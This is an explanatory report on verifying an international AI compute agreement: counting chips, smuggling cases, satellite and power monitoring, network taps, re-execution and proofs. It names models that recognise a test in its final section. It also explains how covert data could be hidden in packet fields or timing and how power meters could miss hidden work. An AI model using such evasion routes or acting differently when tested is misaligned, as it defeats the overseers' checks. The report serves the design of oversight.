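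The first declaration is the hardest to check, because millions of AI chips already exist and no authority has tracked them. Outsiders have only estimates. Epoch AI's database, the best-known public one, relies on financial reports and analysts' figures, as described in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. It counts in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 staff found they had in effect counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent.

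New chips are easier to track. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), whose staff drafted the treaty against premature superintelligence, would put cameras in the factories and have inspectors count components at successive stages of production. The inspectors would also confirm that defective parts are discarded. Probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. But China's chip industry is growing, and its factories would need the same monitoring.

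Once chips leave the factory, the verifier depends on sales and customs records to track them. The American government already tracks some sensitive exports this way. Wasil and colleagues cite its Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check arms deals before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

Customs records are most useful when two countries have recorded the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't prove smuggling, since customs offices can classify the same goods differently and not every server contains AI chips. Still, the Chinese figure is probably more accurate, because selling these chips inside China breaks no Chinese law.

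Getting details of individual shipments usually requires help from a third country. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia was trying to become a hub for chips and data centres, so strict monitoring had a drawback for it.

### Counting on site

Inspectors can ask to see a random sample of the chips in the registry instead of counting every chip. If 3 per cent of a site's registered chips were missing, a sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip 95 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent were missing, it would do so 63 per cent of the time.

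A visit shows only where the chips are that day. If chips could be moved out and back between visits, Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and controls at the perimeter, measures with precedents in nuclear treaties. They also suggest moving chips into a few facilities so that inspectors have fewer buildings to watch. Companies would still own their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

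### A balance with invented numbers

Once the counts are complete, the verifier can draw up a balance like those nuclear inspectors use for uranium and plutonium. The invented figures below describe a country that imports no chips and whose factories are all monitored. Each margin is a 95 per cent range.

| Item | H100-equivalents | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Made in the country's factories | 2,000,000 | ±40,000 |
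| Sold abroad | 900,000 | ±60,000 |
| Located by inspectors | 1,000,000 | ±20,000 |
| Scrapped, with evidence | 40,000 | ±20,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 60,000 | ±77,000 |

The last row is what remains after subtracting sales, located chips and scrap from production. If the four errors are independent, the margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(40² + 60² + 20² + 20²) ≈ 77 (in thousands).

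The number of missing chips could therefore be anywhere from zero to 137,000, or as high as 200,000 if all the errors ran in the same direction.

Whether that matters depends on how many chips a consequential training run would need. The largest run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, an H100 can perform at most 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. At an assumed 40 per cent of that speed, one chip completes about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 81,000 chips.

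| Time available | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 81,000 |
| 180 days | 41,000 |
| One year | 20,000 |

In this example, inspectors have found more than 90 per cent of the chips that should be in the country, but the verifier still cannot rule out a secret run as large as Grok 4's. In Gan's model of a pause, the response window started at 12 months. To rule out such a run within that time, the verifier would have to show that fewer than 20,000 of the 1.1 million chips, or less than 2 per cent, were missing.

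More thorough inspections would barely help. Perfect counts at the declared sites would reduce the margin only from 77,000 to 75,000, because the largest error is in the sales records. Halving that error would bring the margin down to 57,000.

The margins of error also grow with the industry. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of newly sold chips has doubled every nine months since 2024. A 2 per cent error in the production figures would therefore amount to twice as much computing power nine months later, while the amount needed for a given training run would stay the same or fall.

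A member of MIRI's team estimates that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape a determined effort to find all chips, but admits that nobody knows. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take two years with the low estimate and about two weeks with the high one. The number of hidden chips should shrink over time as they wear out, provided that inspectors prevent more from being hidden.

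### How smugglers hid the end user

American export controls are the closest thing to a real-world test of chip accounting. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and a large trade has developed to get around the rule.

The biggest prosecution so far began in March 2026, with charges against three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and false documents listed it as the end user. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent large quantities on to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025. Auditors who came to see the servers were allegedly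 shown non-working replicas. Inspectors who count machines should therefore also check that they work.

In December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to the case. He allegedly used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). The Justice Department says one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. None of this has been proved in court. Supermicro's co-founder pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and two of the other defendants remain at large. Supermicro is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

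Press investigations had already found a gap in Megaspeed's accounts, using the same subtraction as the balance above. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) includes the missing 50,000 in its list of suspected diversions, but says that possibly none of them went to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China, but ownership records did not settle whether the chips went there.

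Among the smaller American cases of 2025, Epoch AI lists Hao Global (1,776 H100s), ALX Solutions (about 1,600 H100s) and Janford Realtor (400 older A100s). A plea deal indicates that the Hao Global chips reached China, which makes that case better established than the much larger ones that have yet to reach trial.

Intermediaries hide the end user because each seller sees only the next buyer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with his company's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said Nvidia could do little about it because the leak was probably at its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The Justice Department's charges against three tech executives in the case do not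 accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement. How much Nvidia knew is in dispute, and a Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what the Commerce Department had told the company (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Any seller in this position has little motive to investigate, since it may lose a sale. A verifier should therefore not rely on sellers alone to identify end users.

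Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. No single organisation holds all the smuggled chips, but together they would be enough for eight training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. Indictments and press reports account for just under 300,000, and the rest of the estimate depends mainly on the share of smuggling that investigators notice, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

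As a cross-check, Epoch AI also multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each sells. This gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The dealers' own figures are shaky. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two earlier estimates by other analysts fall within Epoch AI's range or overlap it, but they rely on some of the same evidence, so their agreement adds only a little support.

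Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. Such late detection helps a prosecutor more than a treaty partner. The charges of March 2026 came about ten months after the shipments of spring 2025. Investigators may well have known earlier, but a rival state with the same chips could have finished a large training run in those ten months.

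### Location checks on chips

A chip that reported its own position could shorten the delay. In the usual design, a server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signals have travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in China. The check reveals only the chip's general area and doesn't require anyone to enter the building.

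Scher and Thiergart consider the timing straightforward. The chip's key is the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer in the chip's place. In 2024 they judged that a version secure against a capable state was at least two years away. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, published in 2026, still says that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker.

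Retrofitting chips may be faster than redesigning them. A small secure processor would sit beside each chip inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and production and fitting another year. But technicians would need access to every chip, so they could retrofit only the chips the verifier had already found. New chips with the feature built in would take over a year to make up most of the world's stock.

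States that buy the chips object to having to trust that neither the manufacturer nor its government has hidden a backdoor in them. The results can also be ambiguous, since a chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off or in transit to another country.

These objections matter most for a treaty between great powers. A commercial smuggler has fewer resources than a state, so a check that a state could defeat might still make export controls much harder to evade.

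### Looking for sites from above

Hidden chips still need power and cooling, and satellite images can show the equipment that provides them. Epoch AI's analysts recognise AI data centres by the cooling units on or around the buildings, the rows of backup generators and the nearby electrical substation. They count the fans, estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, and use that to estimate the computers' power draw. About 80 per cent of the time, the result is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate for a site is 100 megawatts, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 megawatts. On the assumption that each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, such a site could hold between 51,000 and 100,000 of them.

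Satellite images can also be used to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis with official statements, and finds discrepancies at both. It also quotes sceptics who say the number and type of chips are hard to determine from an image.

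Thermal images can add evidence that a site is running, because the machines give off heat that is difficult to mask. Electricity use gives a rough ceiling on how much computing took place. Wasil and colleagues compare this with economists' use of energy figures to question China's reported growth, and they expect coarse measurements to reveal only large violations. Epoch AI reports that average consumption at large AI sites is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so even an accurate figure for capacity leaves much uncertainty about use. None of these signals shows what the chips are computing.

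The largest sites are becoming easier to spot. According to Epoch AI, the highest computing capacity at a single site rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. In 2026 the site with the most capacity was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent as much capacity as Colossus 2.

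A site with a fixed computing capacity, however, is becoming less conspicuous. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power has doubled every ten months. These rates imply that the largest sites get about 43 per cent more computing from each megawatt every year. The same amount of computing therefore needs about 30 per cent less power each year, and less of the equipment that analysts look for.

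Dispersing the chips makes a larger difference. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the 81,000 chips in the 90-day example would draw 113 megawatts at a single site. The Federation of American Scientists considers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts the easiest to identify. Split across 16 sites, the same chips would draw about 7 megawatts at each, and a data centre of that size can occupy an ordinary city building. Scher and Thiergart therefore think searching for buildings may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, but they would not rely on it to find smaller sites.

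Epoch AI's database of sites, compiled from open sources, covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is missing because Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and on recent large sites, not because it is hidden. An intelligence agency with better satellites and more staff would find more, but a verifier still could not treat a site's absence from such a list as evidence that the site does not exist.

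### People who know

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, suppliers and researchers, and any of them might talk, so a large project is more likely to be exposed than a small one. If each insider independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 39 per cent for a project with 50 insiders and 99 per cent for one with 500.

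Money and legal protection can raise those chances. Wasil and colleagues point to the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three informants shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, which agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016. An engineer in a secret state project would face a much greater risk, and the state may physically prevent her from contacting anyone.

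Routinely interviewing many employees is a partial solution, because a meeting with inspectors then does not mark anyone out as an informer. Baker and colleagues expect interviewers to look mainly for inconsistencies between accounts, and warn that better lie-detection technology might help but could also be abused. The inspected party has to agree to the interviews, which are less useful the better its staff can lie.

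Few people have the expertise needed for advanced AI, which helps inspectors decide whom to interview. MIRI estimates that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could keep track of where those few hundred work.

Intelligence agencies can look for a secret project without anyone's permission, by recruiting sources, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. Their findings are hard for third parties to check, because publishing the evidence might expose the source. A state could therefore be certain that its rival had a secret data centre and still fail to convince its allies.

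## Checking what declared chips are used for

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they cannot tell by looking what the chips are computing. A rack training a new model and a rack answering customers' questions may contain the same chips, give off similar heat and do mostly the same arithmetic, multiplying large tables of numbers. The workloads differ in their code and data, which the owner most wants to keep secret. Inspectors therefore need a record of each workload that the owner cannot change later and that does not reveal the code or data.

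Engineers have looked for such a record in network traffic, power consumption and the chips themselves. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) outlines one of the most complete designs, which uses network traffic and is meant for two rival states that distrust each other's hardware. The paper is a working draft that Cankaya published to invite corrections. The system would work with existing AI chips. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10 per cent (ideally less than 1 per cent) as much as the hardware it monitors.

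Cankaya wants enough evidence to identify every forward pass, which is one run of data through a model. Knowing what share of compute went to training would not show whether a state ran an unapproved model, or used an approved one for a forbidden purpose such as fraud. Cankaya considers misuse of an approved model the hardest violation to detect, because the model itself is legitimate.

### From the cable to the answer

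The system starts with a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred, that can exchange data with the outside world only through monitored cables. Guards and cameras watch who enters the building, and sensors detect radio or sound signals that could carry data without using the cables.

A network tap copies everything that passes through the cables in either direction. For each batch of data it computes a hash, a short string of digits that would almost certainly change if the data did. The verifier receives only the hashes. These are cryptographic commitments, because they fix what the inspected party's records must contain without revealing the contents.

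*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap in more detail. Every data packet has some fields with arbitrary values, and a sender could hide a message in them or in the timing of the packets. The tap therefore overwrites those fields and changes the timing. The new values have to be unpredictable, but anyone who chose them could also use them to send a message, so the two sides generate them together. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the tap combines them. A fibre splitter gives the inspected party a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier. The inspected party recalculates the hashes to check that the tap has sent nothing else.

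The inspected party stores the original data and a list of which hashes belong to which job. This could take a lot of storage. Chatbots commonly send each token (a word or part of a word) separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting. Cankaya's reference case is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If the average answer had 500 tokens, the formatting alone would come to 1.7 petabytes (1.7 million gigabytes) a day before compression.

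Later the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them back through a one-way link. The inspected party has to supply the data that produced them. If it has deleted or altered that data, it fails the audit, because no other data will produce the same hashes.

The data then goes into a sealed environment in the inspected party's own building, possibly as small as three server racks, whose only outside connections are the links for challenges and answers. It contains at least three computer clusters with different hardware and software. The inspected party trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the workload to see whether it gives the recorded output, and screens the data against the agreed rules. The environment releases an answer only if the clusters agree. If they find no problem, the answer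 can be as brief as the list of hashes they checked, which is close to the filterability that Daley calls for.

A state could rig its own cluster to disagree on purpose and learn one yes-or-no fact about its rival's data from each disagreement. The parties would therefore set a maximum number of disagreements and investigate if it were exceeded.

| Step | What the verifier relies on | What the inspected party relies on |
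|---|---|---|
| Closing off the chips | Guards, sensors and inspections that would reveal another route out | Inspectors who do not spy or tamper |
| Recording traffic | Its own tap | Its own copy of everything the tap sends |
| Storing the data | The hashes it already holds | Its own storage |
| Choosing records | Its own random choice | A one-way link that it can watch |
| Running workloads again | Its own cluster | The sealed environment |
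| Releasing the answer | A copy of the final message, to compare with what its cluster sent | Its own cluster's agreement, and its own equipment for removing hidden signals |

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other made, but both must trust simple parts such as the splitters, which are fused glass fibres that an inspector can examine under a microscope.

The tap makes it hard to get a hidden job's results out, but the job can still run. Cankaya and colleagues also leave aside chips outside the monitored group and messages hidden in users' prompts, which can contain almost anything. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Researchers at Rice University have already reprogrammed a network switch to clean packets at high speed, but Cankaya thinks a treaty would need fixed circuitry that is harder to attack, and nobody had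 built that yet.

### What random audits can find

Suppose 0.1 per cent of the recorded workloads break a rule and the verifier audits 3,000 recorded workloads at random. The chance that all 3,000 comply is 0.999^3000, or just under 5 per cent, so the verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. Cankaya gives the figures for other numbers of audits.

| Audits | Chance of a find if 1% break the rule | Chance of a find if 0.1% break the rule |
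|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | More than 99.9% |

A given number of audits gives practically the same assurance whatever the size of the fleet. In Cankaya's reference case, 3,000 audits a day would give that assurance while covering about one request in 5.7 million.

The calculation assumes that the tap recorded every violation and that an audit detects each one it covers. If audits detected only half of the violations they covered, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 78 per cent, and the verifier would need about 6,000 audits to raise it to 95 per cent again. More audits would not help to find a workload that the tap never recorded.

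Small violations can also escape perfect audits. In the reference case, 0.1 per cent is 17 million requests a day. If 1,000 requests a day broke the rule, auditing 3,000 random requests a day would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding any of them in a year. Random audits are therefore good at catching violations that need a lot of computing, such as training a model, and poor at catching those where a single answer causes the harm, such as instructions for a weapon.

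### Getting the same result twice

Re-execution works best if the second run gives exactly the same output as the first, but it doesn't always. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With rounding to three digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on how the software divides the work, so the results can differ slightly between runs. Even a tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

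Cankaya's solution is to record whatever determines the order, including the type of chip, the software versions, how the model is split between chips, and how many requests the chips process together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment during inference. With this information, a different kind of computer can reproduce the original arithmetic. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with software not yet optimized for speed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions that Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented another prototype that addresses the problem.

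One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent a match. Companies would have to freeze their software or keep retesting it, the reader argued, and the cost would drive both honest and forbidden work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the inference code for DeepSeek's V4 model does so by design. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the state left by earlier steps, so a verifier can't easily re-run one step alone.

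Cankaya would start by verifying inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Checking only inference is still useful at a site that promises to do nothing else, because the results of a hidden training run should not match any declared inference job. But it leaves a gap for agreements that allow some training and limit its size.

### Whose servers should run the check

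The two sides have opposite interests in who supplies the servers for re-execution. If the verifier supplies them, it can be sure which program ran, but a rival's equipment then handles the inspected party's weights and its customers' messages. Cankaya thinks engineers can realistically keep hidden signals from a data centre below kilobits per second, but cannot eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion eight-bit parameters would take about 250 years to leak, but a two-page, 5,000-character description of a new training method would take 40 seconds. The sealed environment therefore needs much stricter protection than the data centre around it, and its small size makes that more practical.

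If the inspected party supplies the servers, the rival has fewer ways to steal anything, but a server might fake a match. Cankaya would separate the heavy computing from the comparison. A small, simple device trusted by the verifier would pass the inputs to the server but withhold the output that the inspected party has claimed. Without that output to copy, the server can match it only by doing the computation. The device still handles confidential data, so it has to stay inside the sealed environment.

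An inspected party might refuse even that and hide its code from every device the verifier supplied. A match would then show only that some program turns the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs, and the verifier could not tell whether the rules allow that program. The verifier could still limit the size of each record. A million words of text take up a few megabytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, so a record large enough to carry an updated model would stand out. It is unsettled whether such limits could rule out training in smaller pieces.

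For rival states, Cankaya's arrangement of several clusters that check each other seems the best of these options, because neither side has to accept the other's result. But it depends on the clusters sharing no weakness and on a room that leaks almost nothing.

### Wiping memory

A hidden job can run inside the monitored group of machines and store its result until it can be sent out. The verifier could make this harder by having the machines overwrite their memory from time to time, which would destroy a half-trained model, but it is difficult to prove that they have done so.

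Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports tests of a method for checking that a machine's memory has been wiped. The verifier sends a short starting value, and the machine uses it to compute enough numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers stored at random locations and allows one millisecond for each reply. Recreating a missing number would take at least 65,536 hashes, but the processor in Amodo's test could compute only about 40,900 in that time. A machine that keeps answering on time must therefore have the numbers in its memory, which leaves almost no room for anything else.

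The engineers first wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, along with an attached disk. They then tested a server with Nvidia H200 chips. From those results they estimate that wiping a diskless tray of the newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes.

Disks are much slower. A drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 when the engineers filled it completely. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take about 24 hours to fill, which is too long for a company to do often. Amodo is looking into writing to several disks at once and keeping storage away from the AI chips. The machines must also wipe everything at the same time, or data could move from one to another, and network switches have memory that could also hold data. Amodo has corrected its published timings because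 the first version left out part of the security requirement.

### What a power meter can rule out

A power meter is much simpler than a tap, and it can sit outside the machine, where the inspected party's chips and software cannot alter its readings. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy should limit how much computing the chips could have done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how tight that limit is when the inspected party is trying to hide something.

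But the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies, how far the data travels and the voltage. On Nvidia's A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used a common 16-bit format, the range is still 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A meter reading of one joule could therefore mean anything from 460 billion to 910 billion operations.

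The verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced. If the declared work really used less energy than that, the difference could have paid for hidden work. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work occupies, and measure hidden work as a multiple of that same capacity. The energy left over allows hidden work of at most

h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 = 2.14h + 0.26,

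where 0.51 picojoules is the lowest cost they measured for a hidden operation, and 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws apart from computing. Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Since the chip can process an 8-bit format twice as fast as the declared 16-bit one, this second limit is 2(1 − h).

The hidden work cannot exceed the lower of the two limits, which both equal 1.16 when h is 0.42. A meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity, which is more than the whole chip could do in the declared format.

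This upper bound of 1.16 assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at once, and there may be no real workload that achieves this. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also built pairs of runs that used the same total energy, with hidden work in one run of each pair. The most they hid this way was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

More information brings the bound down sharply. Each row below adds a condition to the rows above it.

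| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot exclude (1 = the chip's full declared capacity) |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two language-model workloads they measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

These conditions are hard to meet. Running the declared work again helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and no reliable method of reading it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1. The figure of 0.34 also depends on an assumed difference between the verifier's hardware and the inspected party's. The third condition is an assumption about what a cheater would want to run, which the verifier cannot observe.

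If these fractions held for a site with 100,000 H100 chips, then at 1.16 the meter could miss enough hidden work in about 25 days to equal the training of Grok 4. That much hidden work would take about ten weeks at 0.41 and about 16 months at 0.059, which is longer than the 12-month response window at the start of Gan's example. With a million chips, even the 0.059 bound would allow such a run in seven weeks.

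Kimpson and colleagues tested single A100s, an older chip, and do not claim that their results apply to a whole site. They read the energy from a counter on the chip, whereas a verifier would use a separate meter. That meter would also register cooling and power conversion, which would add uncertainty. However, they used only the total energy, and changes in power over time may also help to distinguish training from inference. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions early work on this.

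### Chips that vouch for their own work

Some processors and AI chips already offer confidential computing, which runs a job in a trusted execution environment and produces a signed statement of the software loaded there. This could show a customer that the model in use is the one that outside evaluators tested. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties a model's answers to a particular set of weights. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes extending these piecemeal features to an entire data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access.

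A signed statement is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. Both sides have to trust the company that designed and made the chip and manages its keys. As with location checks, protection against physical attack is limited, and a data centre's owner has the access needed to carry out such an attack. Chips that can sign these statements are also typically unsuitable for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

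A FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would put a separate guarantee processor and the AI chip inside one tamper-proof enclosure. Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to get a design that rival blocs would accept. The blocs could vet an existing design, but might still fear a deliberate flaw, just as people suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards. The blocs could also design a new one together and make each side justify every choice. Or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. In Aarne and Petrie's example, doubling the processors raises the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure, so they might put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

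Cankaya advises researchers to make the search for a mutually trusted chip a much lower priority. Researchers have shown that a factory could sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have also tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

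For an agreement within the next few years, Cankaya's argument is stronger, because designing new chips and replacing the existing stock would take years. The case for better chips improves over a longer period. Baker and colleagues think features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, since they offer the most direct view of what the chip did.

### Proof without disclosure

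Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a sealed environment. The inspected party would prove that a particular model produced a recorded output, without any of the verifier's devices handling the data. Cankaya treats this as the fallback plan because the proofs take so much computing. zkLLM, a proof system for language models, took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model.

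Random sampling reduces the number of chips needed to produce proofs. At that speed one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 28 chips could produce in a day the 3,000 that give 95 per cent confidence in the earlier example. Cankaya extrapolates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as much work per proof, which would take about 280 chips, or 0.14 per cent of a fleet of 200,000. Nobody has shown that the trend holds for models of that size, but researchers at the May workshop thought it increasingly plausible that proofs would become fast enough to keep pace with frontier models in the coming years.

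The proofs have problems besides speed. They work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions at every step, so the proved output may differ slightly from the real one. Most current systems hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, which a company may also want to keep secret. Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can pass some of these proofs with little computation, so a valid proof may not show that the chips did the amount of work claimed.

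Such proofs cannot settle some questions. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* considers claims whose truth depends on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. The claim that a project counts as safety research is of this kind. The paper proves that no method can verify all such claims while keeping the underlying data hidden. This limit no longer applies if the outside source digitally signs each answer, but then the verifier must trust the source, and the source sees the questions.

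### Choosing between the methods

The table compares these methods using Baker and colleagues' six layers, but it lists FlexHEG devices separately from other network taps, combines the three layers that rely on people, and adds zero-knowledge proofs.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | What the parties must trust | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | On sale, but not yet practical for the largest models | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Weights and data, if someone breaks the protection |
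| FlexHEG devices | No design that rivals both trust | A shared enclosure, and a joint or duplicated processor | Weights and data, if the device has a hidden flaw |
| Network taps with re-execution | Many parts exist, but nobody has tested the whole system | Physical security, simple optical parts and each side's own cluster | Hashes and short answers, or more if the sealed environment fails |
| Power meters and other sensors | Meters exist, but the limits for a whole site are unknown | The meter and its guards | Rough patterns of activity |
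| Zero-knowledge proofs | Working on models far smaller than the frontier | The mathematics and the software | Usually the model's architecture |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Available now | The people who give or collect the evidence | Anything those people know |

Power meters are the least intrusive technical method, but also the least informative. Taps with re-execution offer the best prospect of checking individual workloads on existing chips, but they need the most new equipment and physical security. Baker and colleagues list what engineers still have to develop, including tamper-proof server enclosures, small clusters that both sides can guard, and reliable ways to predict how much power a given workload should use. The workforce is small for a task of this size. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) refers to "a small group of engineers",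 and Cankaya names a shortage of people as one of the field's bottlenecks.

Taps, meters and re-execution work best together. A tap does not reveal a job that sends nothing out, but power readings put an upper bound on how much computing such a job could have done. That bound holds only if the declared work took place, which re-execution can check. Re-execution also shows how much energy the declared work should have used, provided the verifier knows the clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might measure the clock speed, since circuits give off radio waves at the frequency at which they switch, but they have not tested the idea.

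## Checking what developers report about their models and safety tests

A verifier could identify every workload on every declared chip and still not know whether the resulting models were safe. Safety depends on how a model behaves, and most of what outsiders know about that behavior comes from tests that the developer chose, ran and described. To rely on the developer's report, an outsider has to establish that the developer tested the model it actually uses, that the tests could have revealed dangerous behavior, that the report includes the bad results, and that the developer also reports what goes wrong later.

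| What an outsider must establish | Means of checking | What could still go wrong unseen |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one in use | A hash of the weights and a record of the settings | Changes to filters or tools that the record omits |
| The tests were suitable | Outside evaluators with access to the model's reasoning and to internal data | Dangers nobody tested for, and models that recognise a test |
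| Bad results are included | Registration of tests in advance, access to all results | Informal tests that nobody registered |
| Incidents are reported | Legal duties, searches of logs, whistleblowers | Incidents that the developer never noticed |

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

An evaluator can record a hash of the weights during a test, and a signed statement from the chip could later show that the same model is answering customers. But a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools, the filters around it and how much computing it uses for each answer, so the record has to cover these too.

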